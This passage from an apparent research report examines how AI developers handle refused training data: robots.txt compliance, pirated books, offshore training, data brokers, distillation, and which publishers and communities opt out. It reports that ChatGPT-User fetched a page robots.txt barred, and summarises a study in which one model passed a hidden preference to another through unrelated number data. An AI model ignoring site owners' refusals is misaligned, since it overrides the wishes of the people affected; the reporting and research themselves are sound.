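Huawei's crawler obeyed the full ban and Apple's mostly did not, although both companies promise to follow robots.txt. An earlier test that Kim and colleagues cite had a similar result for ByteDance. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the test site, the six whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt did so, and ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

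The individual scores have several limitations. Any program can call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues attribute some of the apparent violations to impostors. Crawlers may also miss a change of rules, because fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt within a week. Applebot and PetalBot collect pages for search, so their scores are only indirect evidence about training. The comparison between countries includes only two Chinese companies, and neither is DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

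Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, instead tested finished models on articles from websites that refused the crawlers of several AI developers. They gave each model one sentence from an article and checked whether it could produce the next sentence almost word for word. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for 112 of 1,796 sentences, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 95 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 65. The prompts for these models listed words that the answer had to contain, which made the task easier.

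The matches suggest that text from sites that now refuse crawlers reached the models, but not that any crawler broke a rule. All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so no site could have refused GPTBot by name when it published them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also have obtained the text under a licence or from a company that resells web data.

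They found a clearer breach on their own web server. They used robots.txt to bar ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while ChatGPT is answering a question, from one directory, and then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page there. The bot read robots.txt and fetched the page anyway. This is hard to reconcile with its perfect score under the full ban at Duke, unless OpenAI changed the bot between the two tests. OpenAI uses a different crawler to collect training data.

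### Pirated books

Robots.txt doesn't apply to text that developers get from somewhere other than the publisher's website. Developers have often gotten books from pirate libraries, which are websites that share copies without permission.

American developers used these libraries heavily. Meta's 2023 paper introducing its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, among its training data. In the *Kadrey* case, the plaintiffs' lawyers later cited records showing that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirate libraries. According to records in the New York litigation, OpenAI had two datasets built largely from LibGen and deleted them before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic's seven million pirated copies led to its $1.5 billion settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since signed the European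 code.

Chinese developers also used shadow libraries. In their 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, DeepSeek's researchers reported using 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive. In early 2025 the operators of Anna's Archive wrote that they had given about 30 companies high-speed access to the collection. They said most were Chinese, but others came from the United States, Europe, Russia, South Korea and Japan. The operators are anonymous and were campaigning for weaker copyright at the time, so their account is weak evidence.

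The available evidence probably makes American developers look worse, relative to Chinese developers, than they are. American courts can force a company to hand over its internal messages, and most of what is known about Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from those disclosures. Evidence about Chinese developers comes mainly from what they chose to publish, and developers everywhere have had good reason to publish less about their data since the lawsuits began. It is therefore unclear whether piracy is more common in one country than in the other, although American developers, unlike Chinese ones, have had to pay for it.

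### Training in a permissive country

A developer can use regulatory arbitrage to keep refused text without breaking the law. It arranges where or how it trains its models so that a looser rule applies.

The simplest way to avoid the rules is to train abroad. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) argues that a loophole in the international copyright system allows this. Any copyright infringement in training comes from copying works, and each country's copyright law by default covers only copying on its own territory. The computers that do the copying can be almost anywhere. A developer can therefore train a model where the copying is legal, then sell it in countries where the same training would have been illegal.

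The final step depends on the finished model not containing copies of the works it was trained on. If it does contain them, as the Munich court concluded about song lyrics, selling the model can infringe copyright in the buyers' countries. The loophole therefore mainly covers text that a model was trained on but cannot reproduce, which is most of the corpus.

The first of three possible ways to close this gap is for a country to apply its own rules to training done elsewhere. Rättzén reads Recital 106 of the AI Act as an attempt to do this, though it is doubtful how much a recital can achieve. He notes that Brazil has signalled similar plans and worries that developers could face several conflicting copyright laws for a single training run.

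Courts could also hold developers liable for a model's output in the places where people use it. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions do not bind the court. This liability would apply regardless of where the model was trained, but a developer could avoid it by blocking answers that reproduce articles. The developer would not need to remove any text from the corpus, so there would be no composition effect.

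The third way is to treat the model as an imported product. Patent law already does something similar by letting a patent owner stop imports of goods made abroad with the patented process. Rättzén proposes revising copyright treaties along the same lines.

#### What Getty v. Stability AI decided

British copyright law has an import rule that might already cover models trained abroad. Importing an "infringing copy" can be unlawful, and an imported article can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the parameters of Stable Diffusion met this test, even though Stability had trained the model abroad (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

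According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, the High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule is not limited to physical goods such as books and discs. Getty still lost because the model contained no copies of its photographs.

The ruling did not approve training abroad, though it is often read that way. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, and Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* describes how the judge later had the court's order state that she had not ruled on that claim. The case therefore left open whether training in Britain would have been illegal. The judge did decide that the import rule allows a company to bring a model like Stable Diffusion into the country even if training it there would have been illegal. For now, this leaves Rättzén's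 loophole open in Britain.

Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy does not have to be an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, British courts could judge an imported model as if it had been trained in Britain, and its developer would gain nothing in those courts by training it abroad.

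#### Has anyone moved?

Rättzén wrote in 2024 that no developer had yet moved its training to avoid copyright law, and no case has come to light since. Stability trained outside Britain, but it used ordinary cloud servers, which companies rent abroad for many reasons. OpenAI told the United States Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers might drive innovation to "a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints", but it was asking for favourable rules at the time and has stayed in the United States.

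Most leading developers would gain little by moving to another country. They already work in the United States, where both rulings on language models have favoured training, or in China, where no copyright owner has won a large award. The rules could still affect where people start new AI companies or put new data centres. Douzenis's *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* cites research which found that countries with permissive copyright produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures per month than restrictive ones.

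These figures are correlations. Countries with permissive rules may also have more investors, engineers and computing power, or may have adopted the rules to please an AI industry they already had. Oxford Economics, the consultancy where Douzenis works, did its own comparison of seven Asia-Pacific economies. Singapore had the most flexible rules and did well, while Australia had the least flexible and did only modestly in advanced AI research. Seven economies are too few to separate the effect of copyright from that of their other differences, and Douzenis accepts that copyright is not the only factor. AI companies and publishers both have a stake in the answer, so it also matters who paid for the research. The article names no sponsor for the comparison and does not identify the study behind the 38% and 32% figures.

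### Letting someone else collect the data

Developers can get data from someone else much more easily than they can move a training operation. Data brokers crawl the web and sell what they collect. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI models has to refuse the brokers' crawlers as well as the developers', and few do. Among the 582,281 robots.txt files that Cui and colleagues collected, 13,495 had rules for OpenAI's GPTBot, but only 1,319 had rules for the crawler of Webz.io, a data broker.

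A developer that buys the data still needs an exception, fair use or a licence, because it makes new copies of its own during training. But the purchase makes copying harder to trace, since the developer's crawler never appears in the publisher's logs. This lowers p in the expected cost pD and leaves D unchanged. The European code does little about the problem. A draft from March 2025 would have had signatories look into whether the compilers of third-party datasets had followed robots.txt, but the final version dropped that measure.

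A corpus from a non-profit works in much the same way and is usually free. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 websites that blocked GPTBot completely while giving Common Crawl's crawler full access, including the site of Elsevier, a leading academic publisher. They also found 197,151 pages in FineWeb from 75 websites whose written policies forbid AI training. Many of these sites had not put the refusal in robots.txt, and crawlers do not check terms of service.

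European law makes non-profits especially useful here, because copyright owners cannot opt out of data mining by research organisations. LAION won its case in Hamburg partly on that basis. But the exception does not extend to companies that use the researchers' datasets. LAION publishes links to images rather than the images themselves, so a company that trains on its dataset has to download every image and needs its own legal basis for doing so. Common Crawl and FineWeb supply the text itself, so developers do not need to visit the original sites.

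### Staying out of a strict market

A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, since the AI Act's data duties apply only to models on the EU market. Meta did something similar in 2024, before those duties began. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute at the time was over data protection.

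Withholding a product from Europe is expensive, because the developer gives up customers in a rich market. It also works poorly for open-weight models, which Europeans can download even if the licence forbids it. It works more reliably for closed models, and this helps compliant developers compete, because Europeans who cannot buy the withheld models use theirs instead.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer benefit from data it never held. Suppose one company buys thousands of law books and trains a model on them. A rival can ask that model a million legal questions and train its own model on the answers. The rival's corpus then contains none of the books, so if their publishers object to its training, it has no books to delete.

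In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reportedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional blocks. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

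The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI contains inconsistencies. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released the original versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but the advisory is less careful than such a serious charge requires.

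China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It had made a similar accusation in July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's best model (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026).

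The ministry named no American companies in either statement. American companies may well have distilled Chinese models, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and some, such as DeepSeek's R1, have licences that expressly allow distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. The American complaint is about broken terms of use and evaded blocks, not the copyright of the people whose work was used to train the models.

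#### Whether values transfer too

If a distilled model also takes on its teacher's values, distillation could weaken the competition effect, because people who switched between the two would find similar values in both. Only a few experiments test this directly.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style but gained little of its factual knowledge. They also produced noticeably less toxic text than before, so they had picked up some of ChatGPT's restraint without separate training for it. The result on ability is out of date, since DeepSeek showed in 2025 that small models can learn much of R1's reasoning from its answers. The result on toxicity still matters here because it shows that training on a model's outputs can pass on a standard of behaviour as well as information.

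Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass a preference to another model through data that never mentions it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters. A Chinese model distilled from Claude would normally have different starting parameters, so it is unlikely to acquire Claude's preferences this way and would have to learn them from what Claude's answers say.

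How much a model learns from its teacher depends on what the developer asks about. The advisory's lists consist mostly of software engineering, mathematics, legal work, writing and customer service. A model trained on such answers might adopt its teacher's tone and advice-giving habits, but its training data would include few of the teacher's opinions about governments. This would fit the conflicting surveys described earlier, in which Chinese and American models give nearly the same everyday advice but sometimes describe political figures differently. But both groups of models were also trained on much of the same English web text, which could produce the same resemblance without any distillation.

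## Whose writing is withheld

Popular websites refuse AI crawlers much more often than obscure ones do, and accurate news outlets refuse them much more often than inaccurate ones do. This supports the second premise, that compliance removes a non-random part of the corpus, although the mix of sources probably shifts less than one would infer from the most quoted figures.

### The websites behind the corpora

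*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of the websites that supply training text. It covered about 14,000 web domains behind three public corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

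"Consent in Crisis" counted a domain as restricted if it completely barred at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI developers and web archives. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the tokens in three corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. In C4, they supplied about 5% of all tokens but at least 28% of those from its largest and best-maintained sources. The restricted share grew fastest for news, rising from 3% to nearly 45% of news tokens among the largest sources in a year.

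Large sources also differ from the rest of the web in what they publish. Half of the top 2,000 domains were news sites, compared with 5% of the random sample, and a quarter had paywalls, compared with under 2%. These sites have something to sell, which probably explains much of the pattern. The Telegraph's search director told BuzzStream, a company that had studied blocking by news sites, that publishers block AI crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange", according to Press Gazette. But *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that large publishers lost traffic after they blocked AI crawlers, so an outlet that mainly wants readers or influence has a reason to allow them.

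More recent data confirm that popular websites are more likely to block AI crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% barred OpenAI's GPTBot completely. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand sites and only 4% among shopping sites.

Few sites outside the popular web opt out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites under the national domains of Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country.

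These low figures are probably underestimates, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on them. Slovakia publishes a full register of its domains, so Lawenda could also draw a random sample there. In that sample, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

A developer that obeyed sites' terms of service could lose several times as much text as one that followed robots.txt alone. Longpre and colleagues estimated that these terms restricted about 45% of C4, give or take around 15 percentage points. Lawenda found opt-outs in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites, but looked only for refusals of text mining or AI training and counted every site equally. Longpre and colleagues also included general bans on crawling and weighted each site by how much text it had.

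### Reliable and unreliable news

The sharpest known contrast is between news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using assessments from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers rate news sites for accuracy and political slant. The paper counts a site as reputable if the reviewers rated it high for both factual reporting and credibility and classed it as pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. Misinformation sites are those the reviewers rated low on both and classed as a questionable source or as conspiracy and pseudoscience.

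They fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven places around the world and searched it for 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely barred at least one AI crawler. More of the misinformation sites had no file and so barred no crawlers. Across all working sites, the shares are about 58% and 7%.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. Archived files show that 23% of reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

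Popularity might explain part of this, because reputable sites tend to have more visitors. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues doubt that it explains everything. Of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, ten did not completely ban any AI crawler. But 14 sites is a very small sample, and comparing reputable and misinformation sites with similar audiences would be more convincing.

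A site's server can also refuse a crawler's requests, which leaves no trace in robots.txt. To test for this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under a neutral name, then under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, changing nothing else. If a site answered the neutral request but not the others, it was probably blocking those names.

Reputable and misinformation sites refused requests from ClaudeBot at nearly the same rate, 24.8% and 25.6%. For Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% for reputable sites and 10.2% for misinformation sites. Yet only about 3% of misinformation sites had disallowed ClaudeBot in robots.txt. Web security companies sell automatic crawler blocking, so many owners of misinformation sites may have blocked ClaudeBot without thinking about AI training.

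The composition effect depends heavily on how a developer collects its data. A developer that applies robots.txt to an old archive, as the Apertus team did, would drop many reputable sites and very few misinformation sites. A developer that sends out a crawler under its own name would also fail to reach a good number of the misinformation sites. The 60% and 9.1% figures measure restrictions in robots.txt, and they overstate the difference in a crawler's access to the two groups of sites.

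### Political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined political slant in two ways. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for 3,668 news outlets and an existing measure of audience for about 15,200 websites. Earlier researchers had built that measure by linking Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recording which sites Democrats and Republicans shared.

| Group of websites | Share that bars GPTBot |
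|---|---|
| Outlets labelled neutral | 58.0% |
| Outlets labelled left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Outlets labelled right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Sites with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Sites shared mostly by Democrats | 7.3% |
| Sites shared mostly by Republicans | 7.0% |

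On both measures, sites near the political centre refuse far more often than partisan ones. Left-leaning outlets refuse almost five times as often as right-leaning ones by the reviewers' labels, but there is hardly any difference by audience. So there is decent evidence that obeying refusals removes centrist writing, but only weak evidence that it shifts a corpus left or right.

The centrist pattern is also new. In September 2022, before the backlash against AI crawlers, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with partisan audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

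Accuracy and moderation are hard to separate in these figures because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues defined their reputable group to exclude strongly partisan outlets, even accurate ones. The figures would also look the same if commercial newspapers withheld their text because they wanted to be paid, and most of them happened to be both accurate and moderate. Outlets that publish to persuade people, including state media, gain from having their text copied.

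### Countries and languages

Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, checked the 15 most widely used news sites in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. Overall, 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers. The figure was 79% in the United States and 20% in Mexico and Poland, and sites in richer countries were generally more likely to block them. The samples were small, so 20% is three sites. Among newspaper and magazine sites, 57% blocked the crawlers, compared with 31% of outlets that had started online.

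Thunderbit, a company that sells web-scraping software, reported in 2026 that 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and no Russian ones blocked AI crawlers. It attributed the differences mainly to the law. That explanation fits Germany and France, where an opt-out has legal force, but not the United States, which has no statutory opt-out and had the highest rate in Fletcher's count. Britain's statute is stricter than American law, yet Search Engine Journal reported that 29% of leading British news sites blocked Google's AI training crawler, compared with 58% of leading American ones. The commercial value of a site's archive may matter at least as much as the law.

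Some news outlets in small countries also refuse AI training. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 publishers that use a newer kind of signal, and those refusing include CamboJA News in Cambodia, two newspapers in Suriname and the Democratic Voice of Burma. A corpus that loses one American newspaper still has dozens of others, but there are far fewer independent sources on Myanmar, so losing one could noticeably change a model's training data about the country.

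Refusals in smaller languages may not be the writers' own decisions. The high Czech figure comes mainly from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it apparently added an AI-training opt-out to its shops' robots.txt files, and the opt-out stays unless the shop owner changes the setting. Lawenda attributes 78% of Czech opt-outs to defaults like this one. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

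Defaults have a large effect because few site owners change them. When a company turns the refusal on by default, between 60% and 95% of its sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to turn it on themselves. In the Czech case, a developer that honors refusals mostly loses product descriptions, which probably have little effect on a model's values. If the company behind a popular blogging service made the same decision, a large part of a small language's personal writing could disappear from such developers' corpora within weeks.

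### How far the mix shifts

Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 articles from reliable outlets and 1,000 from unreliable ones. If it loses 60% of the reliable articles and 9.1% of the unreliable ones, 4,000 and 909 remain. The unreliable share of the articles roughly doubles, from 9.1% to 18.5%.

This calculation treats a percentage of sites as a percentage of articles. A national newspaper and a small-town weekly each count as one site, although the newspaper may have published a thousand times as much. Popular outlets refuse more often, so correcting for size could increase the estimated loss, while nearly all the other corrections reduce it.

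The 60% includes any site that bars at least one of 63 crawlers. In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.7% of misinformation sites barred GPTBot, which would bring the ratio to 5.0 to 1 for OpenAI. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures were 48.2% and 3.1%, which would make the ratio 5.3 to 1. Sites bar less famous crawlers less often. Longpre and colleagues found that when a site barred any of the organisations they tracked, it barred OpenAI in 91.5% of cases but Meta in only 52.2%. Publishers also vary. In IPTC's count, 50.9% refuse none of its 63 crawlers, while 24.2% refuse more than 20.

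Some publishers that block AI crawlers still supply their articles in another way. FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the Financial Times, examined 70 large publishers in July 2026 and found that 57 completely blocked at least one AI crawler. It noted that a publisher may block a company's public crawler while supplying articles to that company through a licensed feed.

How much text a developer loses also depends on whether it applies refusals to old crawls. If it honours them only from the date they appear, it loses new articles but keeps the older ones in Common Crawl's files. It would lose much more by applying today's refusals to those files too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025.

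Quality filters may reduce the effect of refusals. If a filter keeps a third of the reliable articles and a tenth of the unreliable ones, the unreliable share after filtering is 2.9% without refusals and 6.4% with them. Refusals still more than double the share, but the increase is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 without a filter. It is uncertain how well real filters separate reliable articles from unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in FineWeb's educational quality, and the proportion of text that passed the FineWeb-Edu threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But a fluent, well-organised page of pseudoscience may score well for educational quality.

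Finally, other sites republish articles that their publishers have withheld. In the example, if copies of half the 6,000 missing reliable articles remain on other sites, the data keeps 7,000 reliable articles and the ratio is 7.7 to 1. Half may be too low for a famous newspaper, since removing refusing sites from FineWeb-Edu lowered the rate of documents that overlapped with New York Times text by only about a quarter. If nobody copies a local paper, nearly all of its articles would be missing from the data.

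FineWeb provides a rough check on this, because its pages come from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. The share of FineWeb tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the rise, and partisan sites may instead have published more. Their paper also reports much larger increases after 2023, of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing sites, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect from the pattern of refusals. Fan and colleagues likewise found that removing sites that refuse crawling reduces the share of news and increases the share of personal blogs.

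### Europeans on Facebook and Instagram

Robots.txt lets whoever runs a website tell crawlers whether they may collect its pages. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that the people who write on the site may have no say. Someone who posts on a forum, for example, can't decide whether the forum allows crawlers. European data protection law does give people a choice when a post contains their personal data, and Meta has argued that exercising it would leave Europeans with worse AI.

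In June 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. Fratta (2024), writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, argued that without such posts models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics", and Europeans would be "ill-served". Days later the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay. Meta replied that without local information it could offer only a "second-rate experience", so it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe.

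Meta launched its assistant in Europe in March 2025, before it had begun training its models on European posts. It announced the training a month later in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), saying it wanted its models to learn dialects, very local knowledge and how different countries use humour and sarcasm. This is a reasonable argument, because newspapers and official documents contain little informal speech. But Meta did not report how much European posts improve a model, and the launch showed that it could release a product without them.

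Critics mainly complained that Meta gave people a form for objecting instead of asking their permission. In a letter, the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) compared this to an earlier case in which Facebook users could not reasonably have expected Meta to use their data for advertising. People who learn of the training too late cannot undo it. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI, 2025) warned that an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a finished model.

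The Austrian privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 German users of Meta's services. According to noyb (2025), 27% had not heard of Meta's plan to use their data for AI, and only 7% wanted it to. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports that noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, called Meta's claim that it needs everyone's data "absurd and laughable". He also argues that other AI companies manage without this data. Meta responds that Google and OpenAI have trained on Europeans' data too.

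The survey comes from a campaigning group, and people who don't actively want their data used may still tolerate it. But it does show how much the default matters. If Meta had to ask first and only those 7% agreed, the model would lose nearly all the posts, and the remaining ones would come from an unusual group. In the survey, 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to use their data, so if men and women posted equally often, men would have written about 71% of the remaining posts. Asking for consent respects more people's wishes than an objection form does, but the resulting corpus would represent them less well.

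### Indigenous languages

Some communities claim a collective right to decide how their data is used. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) describes Māori data as data about Māori people, their culture, or environments in which they have rights or interests. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty argue that Māori laws and institutions should govern such data, whoever collected it. New Zealand's statistics agency already follows a Māori framework when deciding how researchers may use some government data, and individual tribes have developed their own practices.

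The legal rights that AI developers have to consider are poorly suited to this claim. Copyright usually belongs to an author or publisher and eventually expires, so it doesn't protect a language or a very old story. Data protection covers identifiable individuals. Neither gives a people the right to refuse as a group. A community can keep recordings on its own servers or put conditions in a contract, but once its texts are on the open web, it largely depends on developers' goodwill.

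Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own language technology, has taken the first course. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, believes Indigenous communities must control their data or risk digital disenfranchisement. The paper also cautions that releasing language material openly without the community's consent can backfire, even when the aim is to preserve the language.

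Staying out of training data also has a drawback. New Zealanders use many Māori words when they write in English. *LIBRA* (2025), a test of bias based partly on 367,384 New Zealand news items, notes that these words are scarce in training data and that models often have difficulty with them. A model that handles these words poorly will serve Māori users worse, and it will probably misinterpret other New Zealanders too.

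### Refusal and representation

When a group withholds its writing, models still learn about the group from outsiders' descriptions, which stay in the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about a community, 300 by its members and 700 by other people. If the members withhold two-thirds of their documents, their share falls from 30% to 12.5%, and the model's picture of them comes even more from outsiders.

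This is the best argument against refusing, especially because refusal harms people who did not make the decision. A young Māori speaker who would like a good chatbot in the language gets a worse one if others withhold their texts. No single refusal noticeably changes a model, so each author can sensibly protect their own work while the group as a whole loses its influence on the model.

Communities that withhold their writing can answer that having it in the training data gives them little power over the model. The developer decides how to weigh their texts, what the model may say about their traditions and who pays to use it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the slogan "no language left behind" can serve an extractive arrangement in which companies get cheap data work by promising to preserve a culture. A community that holds back recordings that exist nowhere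 else keeps something to bargain with. It can build its own tools or demand a say in how a developer uses the recordings.

How much influence a group gains over a model by withholding data depends largely on whether the group has data that developers cannot replace and can keep it from them. Te Hiku Media may meet both conditions with unpublished recordings of Māori speech. European Facebook users do not, because each of them decides alone and Meta already has their posts. Objecting protects some of their privacy but gives them no influence over the model.

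Uneven enforcement gives a community less reason to refuse to let developers train on its writing. If only some developers comply, the community loses some of its influence on AI models, while other developers still use its writing without permission. The models that speak its language best may then come from the developers that ignored its refusal.

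## What compliant developers train on instead

A developer that leaves out text can replace it with works whose copyright has expired, with text that anyone may reuse, such as laws and Wikipedia articles, or with text it pays for. How much it needs to replace depends on the rule it follows. The Apertus team honoured opt-outs and lost only about 8% of its English text, so it could have managed without replacing any. A developer that uses nothing without permission loses most of the web, so what its model learns about the world depends heavily on the substitutes.

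### The argument that copyright makes AI biased

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that copyright pushes developers towards text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, which she called "biased, low-friction data". Large companies have other options. Facebook could collect text from its own users, and IBM could buy companies for their data. A newcomer has neither the users nor the money, so it uses whatever text is free, regardless of who wrote it.

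Her main example is a collection of emails from Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud. An American regulator put 1.6 million of the emails online in 2003. Copyright still covers some of them, but no former employee had sued over their use in training, so developers treated them as free to use. Many email tools therefore learned how people write to each other from the emails of one oil and gas company's staff. Researchers have used the same emails to study gender bias at work.

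Old books have a similar problem. When Levendowski wrote, most works free of American copyright dated from before 1923, when published authors were wealthier, whiter and more Western than they are now. A model trained only on those books would learn "queer" as a word for strange or as an insult, so it could not help a teenager who asks whether she might be queer.

Wikipedia is modern and its licence lets anyone reuse it, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, and another estimate put the figure at about 16%. Levendowski noted that the article on the American football player Rob Gronkowski was nearly 4,000 words long, while Stanleyetta Titus, one of the first women admitted to the New York bar, had no article.

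Levendowski proposed that courts treat training as fair use, so that developers could add newer and more varied works. *Fair Learning*, a law review article, also argues that broad access to training data would make AI fairer.

Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to a draft of Levendowski's article, accepted her legal analysis but called the benefits overstated. It pointed out that recent textbooks may be no less biased than Wikipedia. One of Levendowski's examples supports this objection. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a tool that represents the meaning of words as numbers. Google had trained it on Google News articles, and it related "man" to "computer programmer" as it related "woman" to "homemaker". Those articles were recent, professional and under copyright, and Google had access to them through licences with news agencies.

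So adding copyrighted text changes a model's biases without necessarily reducing them. But Levendowski's claim about incentives doesn't depend on her solution. In a footnote, she predicted that newspapers behind paywalls would struggle to have as much impact as free sites such as the right-wing Breitbart. The robots.txt figures for reputable and misinformation sites now show something similar.

Developers that avoid all legal risk are the most exposed to the bias she describes. Leading American companies are less exposed, because they have trained on protected books and news as well as Wikipedia.

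### What a model learns from old text alone

Researchers have since built models very close to the one Levendowski imagined. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright had expired on works published through 1930. Talkie's corpus is therefore roughly what a developer would have if it used only English works that are out of copyright. It includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

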